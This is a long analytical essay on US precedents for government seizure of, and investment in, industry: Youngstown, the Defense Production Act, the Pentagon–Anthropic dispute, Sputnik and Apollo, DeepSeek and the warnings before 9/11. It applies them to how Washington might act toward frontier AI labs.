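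On the evening of April 8, Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer appointed the company presidents as the government's operating managers. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and offered to follow any other course it chose, but Congress took no action.

The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 let Truman ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for 80 days, but he thought the union had already waited long enough, so he relied on his powers as president and commander in chief to seize the mills. The companies sued, and a federal judge, David Pine, ruled against the government on April 29. An appeals court put his order on hold, and the Supreme Court heard arguments on May 12 and 13. On June 2 it ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was illegal. Truman returned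 the mills that day, 55 days after he had taken them. The strike he had feared then lasted more than seven weeks.

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's order to seize the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that this order was authorized by neither. Two laws did allow seizures at the time. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 let the president requisition property, and the Selective Service Act of 1948 let him take over a plant that refused certain military orders. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either law, and said the DPA's procedure was too slow for the crisis.

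### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers remember the case mainly for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress:

- **With authorization.** When Congress has expressly or implicitly approved an act, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes his own powers and everything Congress can delegate. A court would have to find that the federal government as a whole lacks the power in order to strike the act down.
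- **In silence.** When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result is likely to depend on events and on whether Congress acquiesces.
- **Against Congress.** When the act conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution denies Congress any say in the matter.

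Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had set other procedures and in 1947 had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants during strikes. The government reminded him that as attorney general in 1941 he had defended Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of North American Aviation. Jackson replied that the aircraft company had been under direct contract to supply the government, and that his past advocacy did not bind him as a judge.

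To see how the categories would apply to AI, suppose that Larkfield, an invented frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI systems), builds a model that in 2028 breaks into the controls of several water utilities. The next day the president orders the energy secretary to take possession of Larkfield's datacenters and the files that contain the model.

The order would be strongest if Congress had already passed a law for such emergencies, as it had for railroads in 1916, but it has passed none for AI companies. The nearest existing statute is the seizure clause of the Selective Service Act, which covers a company that refuses a mandatory order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. The clause would fit a lab that refused to supply the military much better than one whose product had caused an accident, and Larkfield's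 lawyers would argue that a general-purpose chatbot is not that kind of good.

Without a statute authorizing the seizure, the president would argue that Congress has been silent about AI and that the emergency left no time to ask. Larkfield would answer that in 1953 Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse but renewed the powers to put government orders first and to fund production, which suggests that it decided against giving presidents the power to seize. A court could place the order in either of Jackson's lower categories. The government's position would improve the longer Congress did not object, although silence did not help Truman.

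Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government owed a mine owner for losses during a temporary wartime takeover. Few appropriations could cover a long takeover of an AI company at 2026 investor valuations. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion.

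### What the Defense Production Act allows

Scenarios in which the president takes control of an AI company usually rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed the law in 1950 with seven titles, three of which remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what those three permit.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders, whenever he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defense. It also lets him allocate materials, but to control a material's distribution in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian buyers. The president in *AI 2027*, who sells five companies' computing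 power to a competitor, would presumably have to rely on this allocation power. He could make a good case that advanced chips are scarce, but he would have more trouble showing that the power to allocate materials lets him shut down a company's research.

Title III lets the president make or guarantee loans, buy goods, promise to buy them later, and subsidize production. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in one pandemic law, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. Title VII contains several smaller powers. One lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over actions taken under those agreements. Rival AI labs could use this power to coordinate on safety. Another lets the government collect information from industry.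 President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to order AI companies to report their largest training runs, but President Donald Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to place orders and spend money. Trump and Biden both invoked it during the pandemic, including for ventilators and vaccines. Biden later used it for munitions and clean energy, and Trump for minerals, natural gas and, on October 22, 2026, oil, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In most of these cases the companies wanted the money, so a forecaster can learn little from them about what happens when a company refuses.

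The Defense Production Act (DPA) expires regularly. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, covering all of the Gulf War, and the second came in the autumn of 2025. Most of the act's powers were due to end again on September 30, 2026, though Trump's October order shows that his administration treated at least the subsidies as still in force. A scenario that dates a DPA order to a particular month assumes that the law will be in force that month.

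In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. The bill would also limit the president's use of Title I priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because presidents often declare national emergencies and can do so on their own authority. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. If the bill became law, an order that violated its conditions would fall into the category where Justice Jackson's Youngstown concurrence considered presidential power weakest.

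### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first serious attempt to use these powers against a frontier lab began as a contract dispute. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 that prohibited the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum directing that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

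Under the February ultimatum, the Associated Press reported, Anthropic might lose its contract, the Pentagon might label it a supply chain risk, or officials might invoke the DPA to use its products without its consent. Some experts told the AP that such a use of the law would be unprecedented. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation the US government had attempted, and noted that it came from an administration that had promised to cut regulation. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said that Congress had not passed the DPA to let officials "extort American companies".

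Rozenshtein thought the threat's legal force depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. Title I clearly covers an order for a product the company already sells, but it is much more doubtful that the law covers an order to build a different one, such as a version of Claude retrained to drop its refusals.

The administration had apparently dropped the idea by Friday, February 27, so no court had to decide. Hegseth announced that day that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and give the military six months to stop using its products. He made the formal determination on March 3 under two statutes, a provision of Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the determination under each statute in a separate court and got opposite results.

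In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down the Title 10 designation on August 27. She found that the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, did not apply to Anthropic. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but barred the government from ordering other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and from telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

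On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. FASCSA covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao concluded that the government did not have to show hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The evidence they accepted included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires before it excludes a supplier, but the court treated this as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented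 because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not yet decided whether to do so, and the FASCSA restrictions stayed in force.

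The two rulings fit Jackson's scheme well. The government lost where the judge found that the statute did not cover Anthropic, and won where the judges found that Congress had written a broad enough statute. A forecaster assessing whether a future order against an AI company would survive should look first for a loosely worded statute, which matters more than presidential emergency powers.

The episode also shows that this kind of pressure can punish a company without giving the government control over it. The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions and ended up removing Claude from its systems. Still, other AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon may have learned that it can punish them for refusing.

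### Soft nationalization or a takeover

In 2024, AI governance researchers who expected soft nationalization argued that events would resemble this dispute more than the seizure of the railroads. They expected the government to add controls one at a time as its worries grew, and to take ownership only as a last resort. They pointed out that the AI industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were so closely tied to the rest of their business that removing a lab would damage the whole company. Officials also tend to credit America's lead in AI to private competition, and would be reluctant to end that competition.

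On this view the government does not need to take over AI companies, because less drastic measures can achieve the same security goals. Many have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and export law requires licenses for sales of military goods. In 2008 the government put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big mortgage companies, under federal control and replaced their chief executives. Officials could ask AI companies for reports on large training runs, then require approval for those runs, and later demand a seat on the board.

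The argument about cost is persuasive, since every seizure in the table above left ownership unchanged, even when the business was far easier to run than an AI lab. But the prediction of soft nationalization is hard to prove wrong because it covers anything from a reporting rule to a government-appointed chief executive, and its supporters expect the line between regulation and nationalization to blur. It is useful to forecasters only with specific measures and dates attached.

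Other writers think the law already allows more than this. They argue that officials who believed in AGI could treat it as a military technology under export controls, classify research, or threaten prosecution, and that a company would be foolish to test them in court. Much of the pressure might never reach a court if a few officials visited each lab and asked to stay informed. jhallard goes further, assuming that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law whenever the stakes are high enough.

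Congress moved quickly in March 1918 and could do so again. But a government in an emergency does not always get what it wants. In *Youngstown*, Truman lost within eight weeks, even though the country was at war and he believed a steel strike would endanger soldiers. The government's record of controlling technology is also mixed. It controlled nuclear weapons tightly and missiles moderately well, but it failed to stop the spread of strong encryption, which, like a trained AI model, is software that people can copy.

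### What a government cannot seize

A steel mill keeps working under a new owner as long as its workers turn up, but jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that an AI company is more fragile. There is no settled recipe for a leading model, and a handful of researchers determine whether a lab ranks first or in the middle. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave whenever they like. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

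jhallard then imagines the Anthropic dispute escalating. The government obtains a copy of an existing model, which falls behind its competitors within a quarter. It demands the next one and finds that the refusals it dislikes are part of the training, so it forces the company to retrain. The work takes twice as long as usual, a few senior safety researchers resign, and investors begin to price in the risk of further interference. The company has promised cloud providers tens of billions of dollars for computing power on the assumption that it can keep raising money, and when it can't, the government has to guarantee the contracts. By the end, officials control a company that no longer leads the field.

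jhallard invented the story to show how coercion could defeat itself. The Manhattan Project is evidence on the other side. First-rate scientists worked for years under Army rules because they believed in its purpose. Researchers who thought the country was in similar danger might stay too. They seem less likely to stay in a dispute like Anthropic's, where many of them agree with the company.

The objection also matters less if the government wants to stop an AI project rather than run one, because marshals can shut off a datacenter without the researchers' cooperation. jhallard estimates that a friendlier company could put an existing datacenter to use within weeks if it had the staff, while redirecting new chip deliveries would take months or years. That makes the forced consolidation in *AI 2027* more practical than a federal takeover of an unwilling leading company.

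### What to expect from an order against a lab

Once an administration decides to act, the order can follow quickly. Wilson's proclamation came three weeks after the commission's report, Truman's a few hours before the strike deadline, and Hegseth's formal determination a week after his ultimatum. A scenario writer can therefore reasonably have a president move against a lab within days of a crisis. A scenario in which the government still owns the lab five years later would be inconsistent with all of these cases.

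A court's effectiveness would depend on its speed. In 1952 the steel companies got a final Supreme Court ruling in 55 days. Anthropic waited 177 days for its victory in San Francisco and 206 for its defeat in Washington, and the case was still open in late November. If jhallard is right that a model loses its lead within a quarter, a lab that won after seven months would recover a model that its competitors had already passed. The president's lawyers might therefore accept a weak legal position to gain those months.

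## Sputnik and Apollo, 1957–1969

In the space race, the government mostly paid companies for work they were glad to have, whereas Truman and Hegseth tried to make unwilling companies obey. The space race gives scenario writers a less coercive precedent for AI.

The United States responded to Soviet space achievements with two decisions, made by different presidents more than three and a half years apart. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Dwight Eisenhower responded with new agencies, aid to education and a limited increase in defense spending. In May 1961, after a Soviet cosmonaut had orbited the Earth, John F. Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing. People often merge the two episodes into one story, which would lead a forecaster to wrongly expect a crash program soon after Sputnik.

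### The year after Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit on October 4, 1957. Most Americans had assumed that the United States would be first. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 book on Eisenhower's presidency, the main worry was the rocket, because one that could launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the country.

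The main federal responses came within a year, and all of them built on something that already existed:

| Step | Date | Days after Sputnik | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower announces a White House science adviser | November 7, 1957 | 34 | An existing advisory committee |
| First American satellite | January 31, 1958 | 119 | An Army rocket tested in 1956 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 7, 1958 | 126 | The armed services' space projects |
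| Law creating NASA | July 29, 1958 | 298 | An aviation research agency founded in 1915 |
| National Defense Education Act (NDEA) | September 2, 1958 | 333 | A plan for math and science teaching begun before Sputnik |
| NASA opens | October 1, 1958 | 362 | The same aviation agency's staff and laboratories |

ARPA, now called DARPA, took charge of the military's space projects. Its creation was the first major order after Sputnik, so the trigger lag was 126 days. Congress took almost ten months to pass its first major law and eleven to pass the education act.

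Those intervals would have been longer if officials had started from nothing. NASA's history of its origins shows that 8,000 of its first 8,240 employees came from the aviation agency, and its opening budget was about $340 million. The education act had an even longer history. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to math and science before Sputnik because they doubted that Congress would pass a classroom construction bill while it was fighting over desegregation. *The impact of Sputnik on education* (Physics Today, 2007) reports that school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade. Eisenhower's proposal would have cost $1.6 billion over four years, and Congress turned its college scholarships into loans before passing it. For AI, this suggests that the laws most likely to pass within a year of a shock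 are those already drafted.

The lag between the first warning and full-scale action is harder to measure. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch satellites during an international science program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, so officials knew a Soviet attempt was coming. John Hagen, who ran the Navy's satellite project, Vanguard, told the Senate that in 1955 he had asked for the project to get higher priority and never got a reply. If his request was the first warning and NASA's opening was full-scale action, the lag was about three years.

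Sputnik is a textbook focusing event, but the alarm was strongest among politicians, journalists and scientists. In a survey taken over the following months, 40 percent of Americans had dismissed the satellite without serious thought, and 80 percent believed the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that elites generated the crisis, some out of sincere fear and others because Eisenhower looked vulnerable. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader and a likely presidential candidate in 1960, opened Senate hearings on November 25 and called 73 witnesses. The defense industry and many scientists saw a chance for more government money.

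### Why Eisenhower resisted a crash program

Eisenhower had better information than his critics. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures showed no preparations to deploy long-range missiles. The Soviets were at most a few months ahead in developing them. Eisenhower could have answered the critics by publishing this evidence, and the director of the CIA suggested something close to that, but Eisenhower would not expose the flights.

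Eisenhower also thought that overspending would weaken the country. In November 1957, a committee he had appointed to study fallout shelters went well beyond its task and delivered the alarming Gaither Report, which urged an extra $3–5 billion a year for defense for five years. Its contents reached the newspapers in December. Eisenhower told his advisers that a group in the Kremlin could adopt such a plan regardless of its effect on the people, but he could not. He also did not want to buy hundreds of the existing liquid-fuel missiles, because engineers were developing solid-fuel ones that would make them obsolete. He eventually accepted about $2 billion more for defense.

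Eisenhower had little interest in a race to the Moon. When Republican leaders raised the idea of a Moon probe in February 1958, he said he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, because the country had no enemies on the Moon. At first he wanted to leave space to the Defense Department, but his science adviser, James Killian, persuaded him to accept a civilian agency. Senators at the time were proposing to give the work to the Atomic Energy Commission or to a new department.

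Eisenhower's response to Sputnik fits poorly with predictions that Washington would panic over a Chinese breakthrough in AI. A president with good intelligence may know that the rival's lead is small, and may decline to do what the press demands. But Eisenhower could not just wait out the alarm. He ended up with new agencies, a larger defense budget and a federal role in education that he had not wanted, and his main achievement was keeping each of them smaller than Congress or the Gaither committee would have made it.

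### From Gagarin's flight to the Moon decision

Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space on April 12, 1961. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* gives an almost day-by-day account of the discussions that followed. On April 14 Kennedy talked about a lunar landing with James Webb, the head of NASA, but Webb's cost estimate of more than $20 billion discouraged him. US-backed Cuban exiles then landed at the Bay of Pigs and were defeated within days. On April 20 Kennedy sent Johnson, now his vice president, a memo asking whether any space program "promises dramatic results in which we could win".

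NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, reported on April 22 that Americans could be first on the Moon, in 1967 at the earliest and at a cost of about $33 billion. Wernher von Braun, who led the work on large rockets, thought the Soviets had a good chance of reaching simpler goals first, but that the United States had "an excellent chance" of landing first. Johnson consulted senators and businessmen, and on April 28 he recommended the landing to the president. On May 5, Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight, which was short and did not reach orbit.

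Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing on May 25, 1961, 43 days after Gagarin's flight. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, he requested $531 million for the first year and estimated that the next five would need another $7–9 billion. Congress promptly appropriated the first year's money.

Kennedy's trigger lag was about a third of Eisenhower's, and some of the preparation had again come earlier, since NASA had considered plans for a crewed landing as early as 1959. The warning lag was far longer. If Sputnik was the warning that the Soviets could win in space, the United States took more than three and a half years to commit to an all-out race. In the meantime, NASA's annual budget grew only to about $500 million, even though the Soviet Union kept launching larger satellites. NASA received full funding only after Kennedy took office, Yuri Gagarin orbited the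 Earth and the Bay of Pigs invasion failed.

### What Apollo cost and who did the work

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts US spending on Apollo between 1960 and 1973 at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reports that NASA gave Congress a total of $25.4 billion in 1973. The small gap is unsurprising, because officials at one NASA meeting on the subject complained of discrepancies of 15 to 20 percent.

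NASA's peak share of the federal budget depends on the definition of the budget. Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)* puts it at roughly 4.4 percent in 1966. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 5.3 percent for 1965, when NASA received $5.2 billion. The higher share implies total federal spending of only about $98 billion, which probably excludes Social Security and other trust funds, so the lower share is safer to compare with present-day budgets.

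NASA spent 80 to 90 percent of its money on contracts. Between 1960 and 1965 the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 to 376,700, and by 1966 the agency's own staff had grown from 10,000 to 36,000. Boeing, North American Aviation and the Douglas Aircraft Corporation each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, and IBM supplied its instruments. More than 250 subcontractors made parts, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. The companies wanted the work, so NASA did not have to seize factories or threaten anyone.

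The response to Sputnik and the Apollo program belong in different rows of the table of forms of intervention. The education act and most of the other measures after Sputnik were subsidies and contracts, run in part by new agencies. Apollo was a government-led project by the strict test, because the government chose the goal, set the schedule and acquired the finished spacecraft. The government directed it about as closely as the Manhattan Project, but with little of the secrecy and with voluntary contracts instead of wartime priority orders.

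Webb feared from the start that the sense of crisis would fade. He raised his cost estimates early, at one point to more than $35 billion through 1970, so that the program could survive later cuts. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, and NASA told Congress that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money for 1974. According to The Planetary Society, NASA's share of federal spending has averaged 0.71 percent since the 1970s and is now about 0.36 percent. Even a shock that leads to more spending may do so for only a few years.

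### DeepSeek as a test of the prediction

If the analogy with Sputnik and Apollo holds, Washington will spend more and build new institutions within about a year of a rival's visible success. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek provided a test on January 20, 2025, when it released R1, a model that seemed to match the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent in one day, that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and that President Trump said it "should be a wake-up call".

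Other officials used similar language, usually to support policies they already favored. Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer repeated the Sputnik comparison and warned that America would fall behind if Congress did not lead (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that R1 proved Trump right to repeal President Biden's AI safety rules (Fortune, 2025). Republican Senator Mike Rounds insisted that the country was "on the right track", Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported. At a later House hearing, some witnesses asked for more federal research money and others for a national AI law that would override state laws, according to TechTarget. Members of Congress also considered banning DeepSeek's products.

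The federal government spent little new money in the following twelve months. The White House published an AI action plan in July, but Trump had ordered it on January 23, before the stock market reacted to R1. His Genesis Mission order of November 2025 created a program within that period but provided no funds. The administration also renamed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Congress turned an old agency into NASA in 1958, it also gave the agency a bigger job and more money.

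The National Science Foundation's (NSF) funding tripled in the year after Sputnik. Trump, by contrast, proposed cutting the NSF by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025). Congress did not enact cuts on that scale, but NASA's budget fell from $24.8 billion in 2025 to $24.4 billion in 2026.

The private sums were much larger. OpenAI, Oracle and two partners had committed $500 billion over four years to Stargate, a plan to build datacenters. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, six days before Nvidia's shares fell, but the money was private. Big technology companies were already spending more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which is more than the whole federal research budget, according to Marginal Revolution. The main exception to this private funding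 is that the government began to buy stakes in companies. InvestorPlace's *The U.S. Is Mobilizing for AI Dominance*, published a year later, presents these purchases as part of a campaign to win the AI race, though it is a weak source because it is an investment newsletter.

The prediction was wrong about money and only partly right about institutions. Some writers think this was an unfair test because DeepSeek never overtook the American companies. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* calls R1 a new chapter in the race rather than a Sputnik moment. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* reserves the term for China surpassing American capabilities, and says this is unlikely in the medium term if progress keeps depending on computing power. A Chinese model that was plainly better than any American one might get a stronger response.

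Officials had also received a fairly accurate forecast. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff told people at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said its team had not expected DeepSeek to be the first to catch up. Eisenhower knew in 1957 that the Soviet lead was small, though Congress did not. Similarly, officials who knew how small the American lead was in 2025 may have had less reason than investors to treat R1 as an emergency.

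Party politics probably mattered too. Democrats controlled Congress in 1957 and gained by accusing a Republican president of complacency. In 2025 Republicans held both Congress and the White House, so few of them had a motive to hold months of hearings on how their own president had let China catch up.

### Earlier Sputnik moments

US officials had declared Sputnik moments before. In November 2010 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked whether the clean energy race with China was a Sputnik moment. President Barack Obama told Congress in January 2011 that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more spending on medical research, information technology and clean energy. That August he signed a law capping the part of the budget that pays for research. In October 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a Chinese hypersonic weapon test as very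 close to a Sputnik moment, and Congress created nothing comparable to NASA in response.

If Chu's and Obama's speeches count as one campaign, there have been three well-known American declarations of a "Sputnik moment", including the one about DeepSeek, and none led to anything like the laws of 1958. A full search of speeches and newspapers would surely find more. The speakers mostly used the phrase to ask for money, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than of what the government was about to do. It is therefore very plausible that a senator would call a Chinese model a Sputnik moment, but a scenario should not assume that funding automatically follows.

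The best example of an AI Sputnik moment comes from China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, applied the term to the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, over the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. That July, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI. Officials were already working on AI policy, so the matches may have affected the plan's timing more than its content, much as Sputnik did with the education act.

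Even in space, rivalry no longer drives US spending as it did during Apollo. China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, and the United States plans to return there through its Artemis program. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, projects that Artemis will cost roughly $105 billion from 2017 through its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo in 2025 dollars.

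### One customer and a finish line

NASA was the only customer for the Saturn V, so the rocket depended on federal money and the size of the federal budget determined the pace of the work. Private money weakens this analogy, as it did the one with the atomic bomb. The capital spending that the four big technology companies planned for 2026 alone is more than twice Apollo's entire cost in 2025 dollars. A president who wanted to answer a Chinese breakthrough might conclude from those plans that the response was already under way. Federal money could still change who gets the chips or how well companies guard their models, but it would add proportionally much less than it did in 1961.

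The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye notes in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the government planned and coordinated both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, whereas most leading AI researchers have moved to a few private companies. He prefers a partnership modeled on the 2020 vaccine program.

Apollo also had a clear end point, which Kennedy was free to choose. He asked his advisers for a contest the United States could win, and they proposed a Moon landing, a goal distant enough that the Soviet lead in rockets would not matter. Everyone could see whether an astronaut had landed and come home, and Congress could stop paying afterwards. Nobody can set a goal like that for AI, because companies and governments disagree about what would count as AGI, and a country that reached it first would still have reason to build the next system. A program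 without an end point would be harder to defend in budget hearings and, once established, harder to end.

A rival's success may also be less obvious in AI. Ordinary radio receivers could pick up Sputnik's signal, whereas DeepSeek's claims about its costs met with scepticism in Washington, and a lab that made a decisive advance might keep it secret.

### Energy, chips, schools and research

A defender of the analogy can reply that it is mainly about investment in people and research, rather than building the rocket. Much of the money after Sputnik went to teachers, graduate students and basic research, which private companies tend to underfund because their competitors share the benefits. An opinion piece in The Hill makes this case and proposes the education act, the new spending on science teaching and the creation of NASA as a blueprint for responding to DeepSeek. IFP, a Washington think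 tank, gave similar advice in 2025 testimony to the House. It asked whether DeepSeek had been a Sputnik moment, then discussed what the government should do about research, energy and skilled workers.

This narrower version is more plausible, because Washington already pays for these things. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry after years of worry about China and a chip shortage, without a shock as dramatic as Sputnik. Energy policy could change the same way, since datacenters need more electricity than utilities had planned to supply and officials already have powers to speed up construction.

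But spending on these inputs does not guarantee a result. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two projects with the energy research that the government funded after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and finds that people generally regard the energy effort as less successful. The government spent more in response to two crises, but it had no goal equivalent to a Moon landing.

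US policy since DeepSeek has also matched the Sputnik analogy only in part. The administration bought stakes in companies and promoted datacenters, which suggests that a shock can strengthen support for chips and energy. But it also proposed deep cuts to university science, where the Sputnik precedent would predict the largest gains. Policy on chip exports was inconsistent too. The Hill's contributor expected the new administration to keep restricting China's access to American technology, but in December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. A forecaster applying the Sputnik analogy to AI should therefore have some confidence in predicting federal help for power plants and chip factories, but very little confidence in predicting a new education act.

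## The September 11 attacks and the laws that followed

Unlike Sputnik, which alarmed Washington without hurting anyone, the al-Qaeda attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Congress voted to authorize military force three days later. People who expect an AI catastrophe to shock officials into action often have this kind of event in mind. But the attacks followed years of warnings and several smaller attacks that had not changed policy very much.

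### Eight years of warnings

On February 26, 1993, Islamist extremists set off a truck bomb beneath the World Trade Center and killed six people. The government tracked down and tried the bombers but otherwise changed little. In July 1995 the intelligence agencies jointly predicted further attacks inside the United States. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight*, the agencies listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids and civil aviation as vulnerable.

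Al-Qaeda truck bombs at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed 224 people in August 1998, most of them Kenyans. Thirteen days later, President Bill Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan, then tried diplomacy and covert action. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors aboard the USS Cole in Yemen. Neither Clinton nor his successor, George W. Bush, retaliated militarily for the Cole bombing before the September 11 attacks. Until then, al-Qaeda and its allies had killed fewer than 50 Americans.

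A government commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die on their own soil, possibly in large numbers. In early 2001 it proposed merging the border and emergency agencies into a homeland security agency. In March a congressman introduced a bill to do this, but it did not advance.

Reports of a coming attack increased that spring. In May an anonymous caller told a US embassy that Osama bin Laden's supporters planned to strike inside the United States with high explosives. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* (2004) says that the warning became the first item on the government counterterrorism group's agenda, but that nobody could confirm it. Most of the summer's intelligence pointed to an attack abroad, according to The Independent. On August 6 Bush received a daily intelligence brief headed "Bin Ladin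 Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned activity consistent with preparations for a hijacking, but gave no date, place or plan.

If the 1995 estimate was the first credible warning, the warning lag was a little over six years, about twice that of the Manhattan Project. The Indian Express' *We need to slow down* (2026) reports that Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, said in September 2026 that officials should treat signs of AI systems acting on their own as seriously as the intelligence warnings before September 11. Counterterrorism officials did take those warnings seriously in 2001, but airport screening stayed the same. They also had to distinguish real warnings from many threats that came to nothing, which is easy to forget in hindsight.

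### What followed, and when

| Step | Date | Days after the attacks | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | September 18, 2001 | 7 | Let the president use force against those responsible |
| Emergency spending act | September 18, 2001 | 7 | Provided $40 billion |
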